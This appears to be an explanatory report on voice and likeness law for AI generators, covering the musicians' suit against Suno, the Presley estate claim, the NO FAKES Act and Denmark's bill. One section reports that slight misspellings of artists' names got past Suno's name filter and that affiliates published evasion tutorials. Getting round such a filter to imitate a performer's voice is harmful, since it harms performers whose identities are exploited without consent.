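Some states have stricter requirements. Florida requires a direct link to promotion, and Ohio and Texas require that the person's identity already had commercial value. These differences make a single class action harder, because proof that Suno used a famous singer's identity in Illinois might not be enough to support a session player's claim in Ohio.

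The best-known American case on imitated voices began when Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Although the agency had permission to use the song, a federal appeals court held in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product is unlawful in California.

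In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court upheld an award of more than $2 million to Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in advertisements. Frito-Lay had run a radio commercial with a singer who imitated his gravelly voice. The defendants argued that the jury might have punished them for copying his musical style, which anyone may do. The court replied that the jury instructions covered only the imitation of his voice.

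Judges have begun to apply these principles to AI. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the company Lovo for selling clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a judge let their New York publicity claim proceed but dismissed the copyright claim over the clones. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) explains that the latter claim failed because copyright covers copying a recording, not imitating a voice.

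Google's NotebookLM makes podcasts from a user's documents, and the radio presenter David Greene says its male host sounds like him. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), the judge found his claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". The judge was deciding only whether the case belonged in state or federal court and has not ruled on whether Google imitated Greene.

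The case against Suno is harder than any of these. Ford's ad agency set out to imitate one singer, whereas Suno built a general tool that responds to thousands of names. One of the four original plaintiffs, Ed Calle, is a saxophonist, so his claim can't depend on his voice. It requires a broader idea of identity, like the one that let Vanna White sue over a robot dressed to resemble her.

### From a name to a song

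When the musicians' lawyers entered only "Guy Forsyth", the name of a Texan blues musician, Suno produced a blues song called "Guy Forsyth" with a picture of a smoky room. For Calle's name, it produced Latin jazz and a picture of a saxophone shaded by palm trees. Although Common and Chief Keef are both Chicago rappers, Suno produced reflective music full of soul samples for Common's name and harsh, bleak music for Chief Keef's. The musicians argue that since the lawyers supplied only a name, everything else that identified the artist must have come from Suno.

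Suno has not published the details of its system, so the complaint describes how comparable ones work. A program called a neural codec compresses each second of a recording from as many as 48,000 measurements to about 150 steps, then describes each step with a series of increasingly precise codes. The complaint compares this to finding a grain of salt on a chessboard whose 64 squares each contain a smaller chessboard, with the pattern repeating at each level. Four levels can distinguish $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, positions.

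A second network, of the type used in chatbots, then learns to predict each audio code $a_t$ from the earlier codes and a text $c$:

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\, c)$$

If $c$ includes a singer's name whenever the codes contain that singer's voice, the network learns to link the name with the voice, as an image generator links a name with a face. To make a new song, the network generates codes one at a time, and the codec turns them into sound.

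Suno says it does not use artists' names as a category of training data. That should weaken the link between artists' names and their recordings, though names could still reach the model through other text that accompanies the recordings.

The sound of the voice is better evidence of what Suno's music model learned than the lyrics or pictures are. Given a slightly altered version of Michael Jackson's name, Suno generated lyrics about a moonwalk and a glove, and a cover showing a white glove. A general language model could make those associations without having been trained on any of his recordings, and could then send the music model the prompt "1980s pop-funk". For the voices, the complaint offers the lawyers' own descriptions, for example that the blues singer Buddy Guy's name produced vocals with his timbre and phrasing. It reports no test with independent listeners and does not state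 how many names the lawyers tried.

The complaint also shows how an imitation could end up in an advertisement. Paying subscribers can save the voice from a generated song and reuse it. The lawyers entered the name of the country group The Chicks, saved the resulting voice, and used it in a jingle for Ford, the company in Midler's case.

### Suno's arguments and the November order

On 3 November Suno asked the court to dismiss the suit. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that Suno drew a comparison with a producer in a studio who asks for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". Suno argued that the First Amendment protects using a name as shorthand for a style. It also argued that Congress chose not to protect musical style, and that state publicity law can't be used to protect it instead.

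*Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) adds that Suno called the prompt the user's act, not its own. Midjourney uses the same defence against the studios. Suno also said the original plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live.

The studio comparison is persuasive about the prompt a user types but less so about the resulting song, because Midler's case also began with people in a studio asking for a certain sound. The important question is whether listeners hear Isbell's voice in the song or only the kind of music he plays.

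The Greene ruling helps the musicians on the conflict with copyright law, because the judge treated a voice as something copyright does not cover. But that reasoning depended on Greene's complaint being about NotebookLM's output. Isbell and the others also claim that Suno took their identities during training. That claim looks more like one about copied recordings, so Suno has a better chance of defeating it. The Massachusetts court also doesn't have to follow the California rulings.

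On 24 November the musicians filed an amended complaint that added 16 plaintiffs, for a total of 20. They include The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig, and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. According to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026), the living new plaintiffs come from ten more states, including Illinois, California and New York, which addresses much of Suno's objection about where the plaintiffs live.

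The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion "in light of the amended complaint". An amended complaint replaces the original, so the motion concerned a complaint that was no longer in effect. Suno can make the same arguments again. Kelley has not yet ruled on any of the arguments about names, voices or free speech, though Houghton takes the order as a sign that name prompts are becoming a major legal liability.

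The amended complaint also covers Suno's newest model, v6, released in September 2026. Suno says it built v6 from scratch using only music licensed from companies such as Warner Music Group and BMG. The musicians argue that a label's licence for a recording does not include the performer's identity. Warner seems to accept this, since its agreement with Suno lets artists choose whether to allow new songs that use their names and voices.

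The musicians allege that v6 still responds to artists' names in prompts. They say "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk with an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. If they are right, licensed training data has not solved the problem, though these examples again show a musician's instrument and genre more clearly than his voice.

### The Presley estate, LeBron James and a Tokyo voice actor

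On 6 November the companies that control Elvis Presley's music, name and image sued Suno in California under copyright law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the companies submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. They want damages, an order against further infringement, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in training datasets.

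Copyright could apply if Suno copied Presley's recordings for training or if its output reproduces one of his songs, while the ELVIS Act could apply to a completely new song in his voice. Copyright also offers large fixed damages for each work. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that Presley's side and the owners of Eminem's music, who sued separately, are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars. Isbell's group gave up the possibility of such damages in exchange for a case that doesn't depend on who owns the recordings.

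The ELVIS Act can also make a company liable for supplying a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Suno could argue that most of its songs imitate nobody in particular. A separate part of the Act covers anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice available to the public without authorisation, which better suits a claim about particular songs. Presley's side may also have to show that his publicity rights still exist. He died in 1977, and in Tennessee these rights last more than ten years after death only if someone keeps using them commercially.

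The basketball player LeBron James has sued an app that used generated pictures of him. The defendant used an AI tool but didn't make it, so the case is closer to Midler's. A business that chooses to use a picture of a famous athlete commercially can't say a customer made that decision. If James wins, the ruling may do little to settle whether the company that built the generator is also liable.

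In September 2026 the Tokyo District Court considered a voice actor's complaint about more than 180 TikTok videos that used an AI clone of his voice. He lost because the videos were already gone, and the court did not decide whether they had infringed his rights. But it stated that using someone's voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can violate publicity rights, reportedly a first in Japan.

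### Why blocking names does not settle the question

Suno used to refuse prompts that contained an artist's name and ask the user to change them. It now often replaces the name with genre labels and makes a song anyway. "Taylor Swift" becomes "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop". As with prompt rewriting in image services, the new labels may still prompt for the artist indirectly. The musicians allege in their complaint that Suno replaced the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe but still produced a song with his bright, slightly nasal vocals.

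Four broad labels could describe hundreds of singers, so they seem unlikely to reproduce Swift's voice by themselves. A researcher could check by typing the labels instead of her name and comparing the songs. If her name produced songs that sounded more like her, the model would be receiving more than the labels.

The filter also misses many names. Small changes in spelling got several stars' names past it, and it accepted the names of less famous musicians, such as Forsyth, unaltered. People who earn commissions for bringing Suno new subscribers have published tutorials on avoiding the filter, and the musicians cite these tutorials as evidence that Suno profits from imitation.

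A longer list would catch more names but also block more innocent requests. Common, Queen and Journey are all famous acts, but a user might want a song about a queen's journey. Suno could use a language model to judge from context whether a prompt refers to a musician. That would reduce these errors, but indirect prompts could still get through.

When Suno's filter replaces an artist's name, it shows the user the message "We don't reference artists directly". The musicians argue that this proves the system recognised the artist. The filter did recognise the artist, but any list of blocked names would do the same, so the message is not evidence of what the music model has learned.

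### Recognising a voice

Suno says it works with other companies to screen uploaded recordings and lyrics. Like YouTube's Content ID, this screening can catch a copy of a Presley track but not a new song in his voice. To catch the new song, Suno would need a voice matcher that separates the singing from the instruments and then compares voice embeddings, as a face matcher compares face embeddings.

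Singers are hard to identify by voice because the same person can whisper, growl or sing falsetto, and producers add effects and layers of harmony. Singers in one genre also learn from each other, so two blues singers may sound more alike than one singer's ballad and rock song. *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification* (2024), by researchers at the music service Deezer, reports that their models identified real singers well but did worse on AI clones of them, especially when the recording included the instruments. Songs prompted only by a name or a style are probably looser imitations than deliberate clones, so they should be even harder to match to a singer. As with faces, false matches would also become more common as more people enrolled.

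The Illinois test is whether an ordinary listener would identify the person, which even an accurate matcher wouldn't measure. This could be tested by playing people songs made from Forsyth's name, mixed with songs made from a description of swampy blues-rock with a male singer. If people who know his music couldn't tell which songs were made from his name, Suno's claim that a name is only shorthand for a genre would look much stronger.

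A voice matcher could also create legal trouble. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects a "voiceprint", with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The musicians claim that Suno made voiceprints when it compressed their recordings and linked them to their names. That is debatable, because a codec learns to reproduce sound, not to identify people, and an ordinary MP3 file with the singer's name on it also contains enough information to recognise the voice.

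The embeddings in a voice matcher would fit the word "voiceprint" much better, since their purpose is to identify someone. Suno already asks users for consent before they save their own voices, and it could ask musicians too. But a singer in Illinois who wanted nothing to do with Suno would have to give it a voiceprint to be protected from imitation.

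## The NO FAKES Act and Denmark's bill on faces and voices

The musicians suing Suno rely on state publicity laws because the United States has no federal right over a person's face or voice. The NO FAKES Act would create one for everyone, famous or not. A Danish bill would create a similar right by amending the country's Copyright Act. Both bills mainly target people who share imitations and the sites that host them, and place few obligations on companies that build generators.

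The American bill, S. 4591, is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Senators introduced it on 20 May 2026, with eight sponsors from each party. On 18 June the Judiciary Committee approved a revised text by unanimous voice vote, as Donaldson (2026) reports. The bill then stalled because Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to it on 30 September and 17 November.

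### What the federal right covers and how long it lasts

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The replica must either show a performance the person never gave or alter a real one enough to change its fundamental character. This definition excludes a cartoon or an ordinary photograph of Robert Downey Jr. It also excludes Iron Man with his visor down, because the bill protects people and not characters.

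Each person would have the right to authorise replicas of themselves. They could license this right but not sell it outright while alive, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A licence from a living adult could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for a child could last at most five years, would need a court's approval, and would end when the child turned 18. These rules would not apply to licences under a union agreement that covers digital replicas.

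After death the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show recent authorised public use of the voice or likeness. The committee made this easy for performers' families by counting a film or recording on sale as such use. An actor whose films stay on a streaming service could therefore be protected for the full 70 years, while a schoolteacher's protection would usually lapse after ten.

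The bill also covers people who died long ago, if their heirs register within 90 days of the law taking effect and can show recent use. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could keep control until 2038 and Elvis Presley's until 2047. Bela Lugosi died in August 1956, so the 70-year limit has already passed for him.

### The person who posts and the maker of the tool

Someone becomes liable by sharing an unauthorised replica with the public, not just by making one, and only if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. A person or company that isn't an online service escapes liability by removing the replica as soon as feasible after learning that it is unauthorised. That protects a cinema that unknowingly showed a fake, but probably not someone who knew from the start.

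The maker or distributor of a tool is liable only if the tool meets one of three tests:

- Its primary design purpose is to produce replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
- It has only limited commercial value for anything else.
- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, promotes it as a product for making such replicas.

An adapter that teaches an open model one actress's face would almost certainly pass the first test. A general image generator would not, and the bill expressly protects its developer from direct and secondary liability for replicas that users share. This resembles the rule for contributory copyright infringement after *Cox*.

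The words "specifically identified" seem to leave a large gap, because a face-swapping app or voice cloner that works on any upload isn't designed for a particular person. Its maker could argue that none of the three tests applies, even if most customers use it on people who never agreed. Someone who uploads adapters of named celebrities couldn't argue this. The most prolific uploader in Hawkins and colleagues' count had posted 975 models tagged "Celebrity". At the bill's minimum of $5,000 for each product, a similar collection posted after the law took effect could cost $4.9 million.

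### Takedown and a narrow staydown duty

Sites that mainly show users' uploads, such as YouTube and TikTok, would have to register an agent to receive complaints. A valid complaint identifies the person and the material, and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies. To avoid liability, the site would then have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and notify both the complainant and the uploader. The Take It Down Act, by comparison, sets a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images.

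These sites would also have a staydown duty. After processing a complaint, they would have to remove later uploads that match the digital fingerprint of the reported file. The bill allows any fingerprinting method if it is "effectively certain" not to confuse two different pieces of material. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file, easily meets that standard, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A looser fingerprint would still match after cropping or compression, but it could also match different files that look alike, which makes it less likely to meet the standard.

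The duty therefore avoids the false matches that searching for faces produces, but it doesn't cover a new fake of the same person. It also doesn't cover tools, so if a website removes an adapter after a complaint and another user uploads the identical file, the victim has to complain again. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage services can join the takedown system voluntarily and have no staydown duty.

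The bill requires no other monitoring. It also provides that voluntarily using a tool to remove content does not by itself prove that a company knew of a particular violation. This avoids one drawback of filtering under copyright law.

### Getting a video back

An uploader who thinks a removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The counter-notice must include a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary, the uploader's address and telephone number, a statement under penalty of perjury, and agreement to be sued in a federal court. The site may then restore the video, but no sooner than 14 days after receiving the counter-notice, so a satirist who loses a video ten days before an election would not get it back until after the vote. The site may not restore the video if the person depicted has sued, and the bill never requires it to do so.

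A person who has sent a valid complaint can ask a court clerk to order the site to identify an anonymous uploader. The clerk must issue the order if the paperwork is complete, even though no judge has considered whether the video was lawful. This may be the only way for the victim of a malicious fake to find out whom to sue, but a politician could also use it to identify a critic.

Under the NO FAKES Act, anyone who knowingly misrepresents a video as unauthorised in a complaint, or fails to consider in good faith whether an exception applies, owes at least $25,000. False counter-notices carry the same penalty, which will probably deter amateur film-makers more than film stars with lawyers.

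The table shows the fixed damages for violations. A victim can instead claim actual losses plus the violator's profits, if these come to more.

| Who broke the rule | Sharing a replica | Supplying a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per tool |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per tool |
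| Any other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |

Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. A winning plaintiff would always recover legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. Labelling a replica as AI-made or unauthorised would not be a defence.

### The exceptions and the case against the bill

The NO FAKES Act exempts news, documentaries and biographies, as well as "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". It also exempts fleeting uses and advertisements for exempt works. A pupil's film about King and the Montgomery bus boycott would be lawful unless it gave the false impression that it was genuine footage. None of the exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

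Critics say the exceptions will not protect lawful speech in practice. *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the bill will make such speech easier to suppress. The EFF signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill in that form. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), also from the EFF, objects that the bill adds a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the privacy harms of replicas. FIRE, an American free speech group, also opposes the bill.

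The damages rules give a site good reason to remove satire, even though satire is exempt and false complaints are expensive. Suppose a site receives a complaint about a video and thinks there is a 90% chance that a court would call it satire. Leaving the video up carries a 10% chance of paying $25,000, which is an expected cost of $2,500, plus legal fees. Removing it costs almost nothing, since few individual videos earn a site close to $2,500.

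Under one clause, a site that had an "objectively reasonable belief" that material was not a digital replica owes only actual damages if a court later disagrees. The clause does not cover a realistic satirical video of a senator, which is plainly a replica, so the site has to judge whether the use is exempt. Extending the clause to reasonable mistakes about the exceptions would meet much of the objection, and victims could still sue the person who posted the video.

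The staydown duty creates a similar problem. A journalist might repost a reported fake, unaltered, with a caption explaining that it is false. The bill exempts this use, but the repost has the same fingerprint as the reported file, and software that matches files cannot take the caption into account. The site therefore has to remove the repost to be sure of its protection from liability.

### Cruz, Blackburn and the performers

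On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and one of the lead sponsors, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a formal vote unless a senator objects. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz objected, saying the bill wasn't ready. He asked whether it could apply to AI images and videos like those President Trump shares, or to the satirical publication *The Onion*.

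*The Onion* would have a strong defence under the satire exception. Political posts are harder to judge, because a realistic video of an opponent can be commentary, deception or both, and a court would have to decide whether the commentary was "bona fide". Blackburn replied that the bill doesn't threaten free speech and would help stop online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Stopping scams is a good reason to act against fake endorsements and cloned voices, but sites might still remove lawful videos to be safe.

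Chris Coons of Delaware, the leading Democratic sponsor, called the NO FAKES Act "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", after hearings, technical advice and committee votes. The committee was unanimous, but according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Cruz and two other Republicans raised First Amendment concerns at the time, and the Democrat Alex Padilla drew attention to the bill's demands on platforms.

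Besides free speech, the deadlock may also reflect an earlier dispute between Cruz and Blackburn over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to combine NO FAKES with child-safety rules and limits on state AI laws. Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump this package could not realistically pass the Senate.

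Performers' representatives see the delay as harmful. Bryan Lourd, who runs Creative Artists Agency, called for federal protection again in November (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The RIAA, which represents American record companies, calls the bill a measured approach that would reduce costly litigation. Its members have their own interest in the bill, because a label with an exclusive contract could sue over a replica of its artist. The label could do so even if the artist didn't mind a fan's imitation but hadn't formally authorised it.

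Technology companies also support the bill. *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2026), from María Elvira Salazar's office, lists OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok as endorsers alongside the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI probably supports the bill for its protection of general-purpose tools. YouTube already runs a fingerprint system and a complaints procedure, so the new duties would cost it less than they would cost a small competitor.

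### State laws would mostly remain

NO FAKES would leave much of existing state law in place, although Blackburn has described it as part of "one set of rules" for AI. The bill would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, except claims under state law that existed on 2 January 2025. It would also preserve state laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, whatever their date.

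Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024 and would therefore remain in force. Its rule for tools is broader than the federal bill's because the tool doesn't have to target a specifically identified person. The voice cloner that the federal bill doesn't cover could still violate Tennessee law.

California passed two replica laws in 2024, and both took effect one day before the cut-off, probably not by coincidence. One restricts replicas of dead people in films and recordings. The other makes some contract terms unenforceable if they let a studio replace a performer's work with a replica without properly describing how it will be used. Heirs in California would also keep the state's 70 years of protection without having to show recent use every five years.

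New York's 2021 law on dead performers would also remain in force. It lets a film-maker avoid liability for some replicas by including a clear disclaimer. A disclaimer is no defense under the federal bill, so a film-maker could comply with New York law and still owe federal damages. The state changed its rules for dead people's likenesses in December 2025, and courts might have to decide whether the changes count as existing law.

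The older publicity laws behind the musicians' case against Suno would also mostly remain in force. The NO FAKES Act's protection for general-purpose tools applies only to claims under the Act itself, so it would not end that suit or prevent similar ones.

### The Danish bill

Denmark's bill returned to parliament on 8 October 2026, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. An earlier version never became law, though many articles about it report that Denmark has already given people copyright in their own faces. The rules would be part of the Copyright Act, but "copyright" is a loose description because a face is not a creative work and the person would not have to create or register anything.

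The Danish bill's central rule bans sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's features, such as their face or voice, without their consent. A separate rule protects performers against imitations of their performances. A singer could use the general rule against a fake interview and the performers' rule against a fake concert. Both protections last for 50 years after death, whether or not the person was famous. This is simpler than the American system because heirs don't have to renew the protection.

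Denmark's bill has an exception for satire, parody and similar expression. In the draft the culture ministry published for consultation in 2025, the exception didn't cover misinformation that could, in the particular case, seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. This limit is meant to stop people from excusing harmful deception as a joke. But to apply it, a platform would have to predict how viewers will react, which is harder than deciding whether a video is satirical.

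Enforcement would rely on the EU's Digital Services Act. An imitation that breaks the Danish rule would be illegal content, so a platform that knows about it and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. The Digital Services Act sets no deadline for removal. It also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads, so the Danish bill has no equivalent of the American staydown duty. Courts can still order a site to remove copies of particular material.

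In Denmark, uploaders have better protection than under NO FAKES. A platform must give reasons for removing their material, and all but the smallest platforms must offer a free complaints procedure that doesn't require a notary. Someone without a lawyer can therefore realistically challenge a removal, though a lawful video may not return quickly.

### A lookalike, a satire and a meme

Neither bill applies if an advertiser hires a lookalike of a film star and films him with an ordinary camera, because the footage is not computer-generated. The star would have to rely on older law, as Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis did when she sued Dior.

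The answer changes if the advertiser uses AI to put the lookalike on a motorcycle, because viewers may readily identify the replica as the star. The American bill excuses a "purely coincidental" resemblance only if the real person is not publicly recognised or their likeness has no commercial value. An advertiser who chose the lookalike for his resemblance could not call it coincidental. Neither the bill nor the Danish rule specifies whose consent counts when two people look alike. The Danish rule requires consent from the person imitated, but the star and the lookalike would disagree about which of them that is.

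The satirical video is a realistic clip of a finance minister announcing that the government will freeze all bank accounts tomorrow, intended as a joke about tax policy. Under the NO FAKES Act, an American court would ask whether the clip was genuine satire. The act has no separate rule against deceptive satire, though a judge might find that a convincing false announcement was not "consistent with the public interest". In Denmark, the clip could lose its protection as satire if it was likely to send people running to their banks. An obviously absurd version, in which the minister promises to pay every taxpayer's debts in chocolate coins, should be allowed in both countries.

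If someone makes a meme by captioning a real photograph of a woman asleep on a train, neither bill helps her, because the picture is not a digital imitation. Both bills probably apply if someone animates the photograph so that she appears to snore and shout insults, even though she isn't famous. A satire defense seems weak when the clip makes no point about her or anything else.

She has some advantages under the American bill. She could learn the poster's identity, claim $5,000 without proving any loss, and recover her legal fees. The bill would also help with many of the bikini pictures that Grok made, which fall outside the Take It Down Act. In both countries, however, she first has to find the video.

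### What a developer would have to do

Either bill would impose almost no new duties on the developer of a generator that gives each picture only to the customer who asked for it. The NO FAKES Act covers public display, distribution and transmission. The clause ends with "otherwise making available to the public", which suggests that all the listed acts must be public, though a lawyer might argue that sending a file to one customer is a transmission. If a user made an advertisement with Downey holding a bottle of mouthwash, the company that published it would be liable, but the developer of a general-purpose generator would not.

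The developer's main duty would concern marketing. It would not have to filter prompts, remove faces from its training data, erase anyone from the model or inspect its outputs. If it promoted its generator as a way to make unauthorised videos of a named actor, the generator could become a prohibited tool. The fixed damages of $25,000 would be minor for a large company, but it would also lose its protection against claims over the replicas that users share, and those claims could cost far more. Partners' advertisements count if the developer knows about them and is working with the partner, so tutorials by people who earn commission could count too.

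A developer that displays its users' creations also takes on a platform's duties. Under the NO FAKES Act, the Sora app would have needed an agent for complaints, a takedown procedure and fingerprint matching for its public feed. Under Denmark's bill, a developer with a public feed would also have to act on reports. A developer that published imitations itself, for example in its own advertisements, would need the consent of the person imitated.

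The duty to build safeguards into a generator comes from other laws. In the EU, the AI Act's new ban on non-consensual intimate imitations applies to the provider of the system, whether or not anyone shares the result. A developer whose generator had no public feed could switch off its filters for celebrities' faces without breaking the NO FAKES Act or the Danish bill, as long as its advertisements named nobody. It would still have to prevent non-consensual sexual imitations in the EU and face claims under older state laws in the United States.
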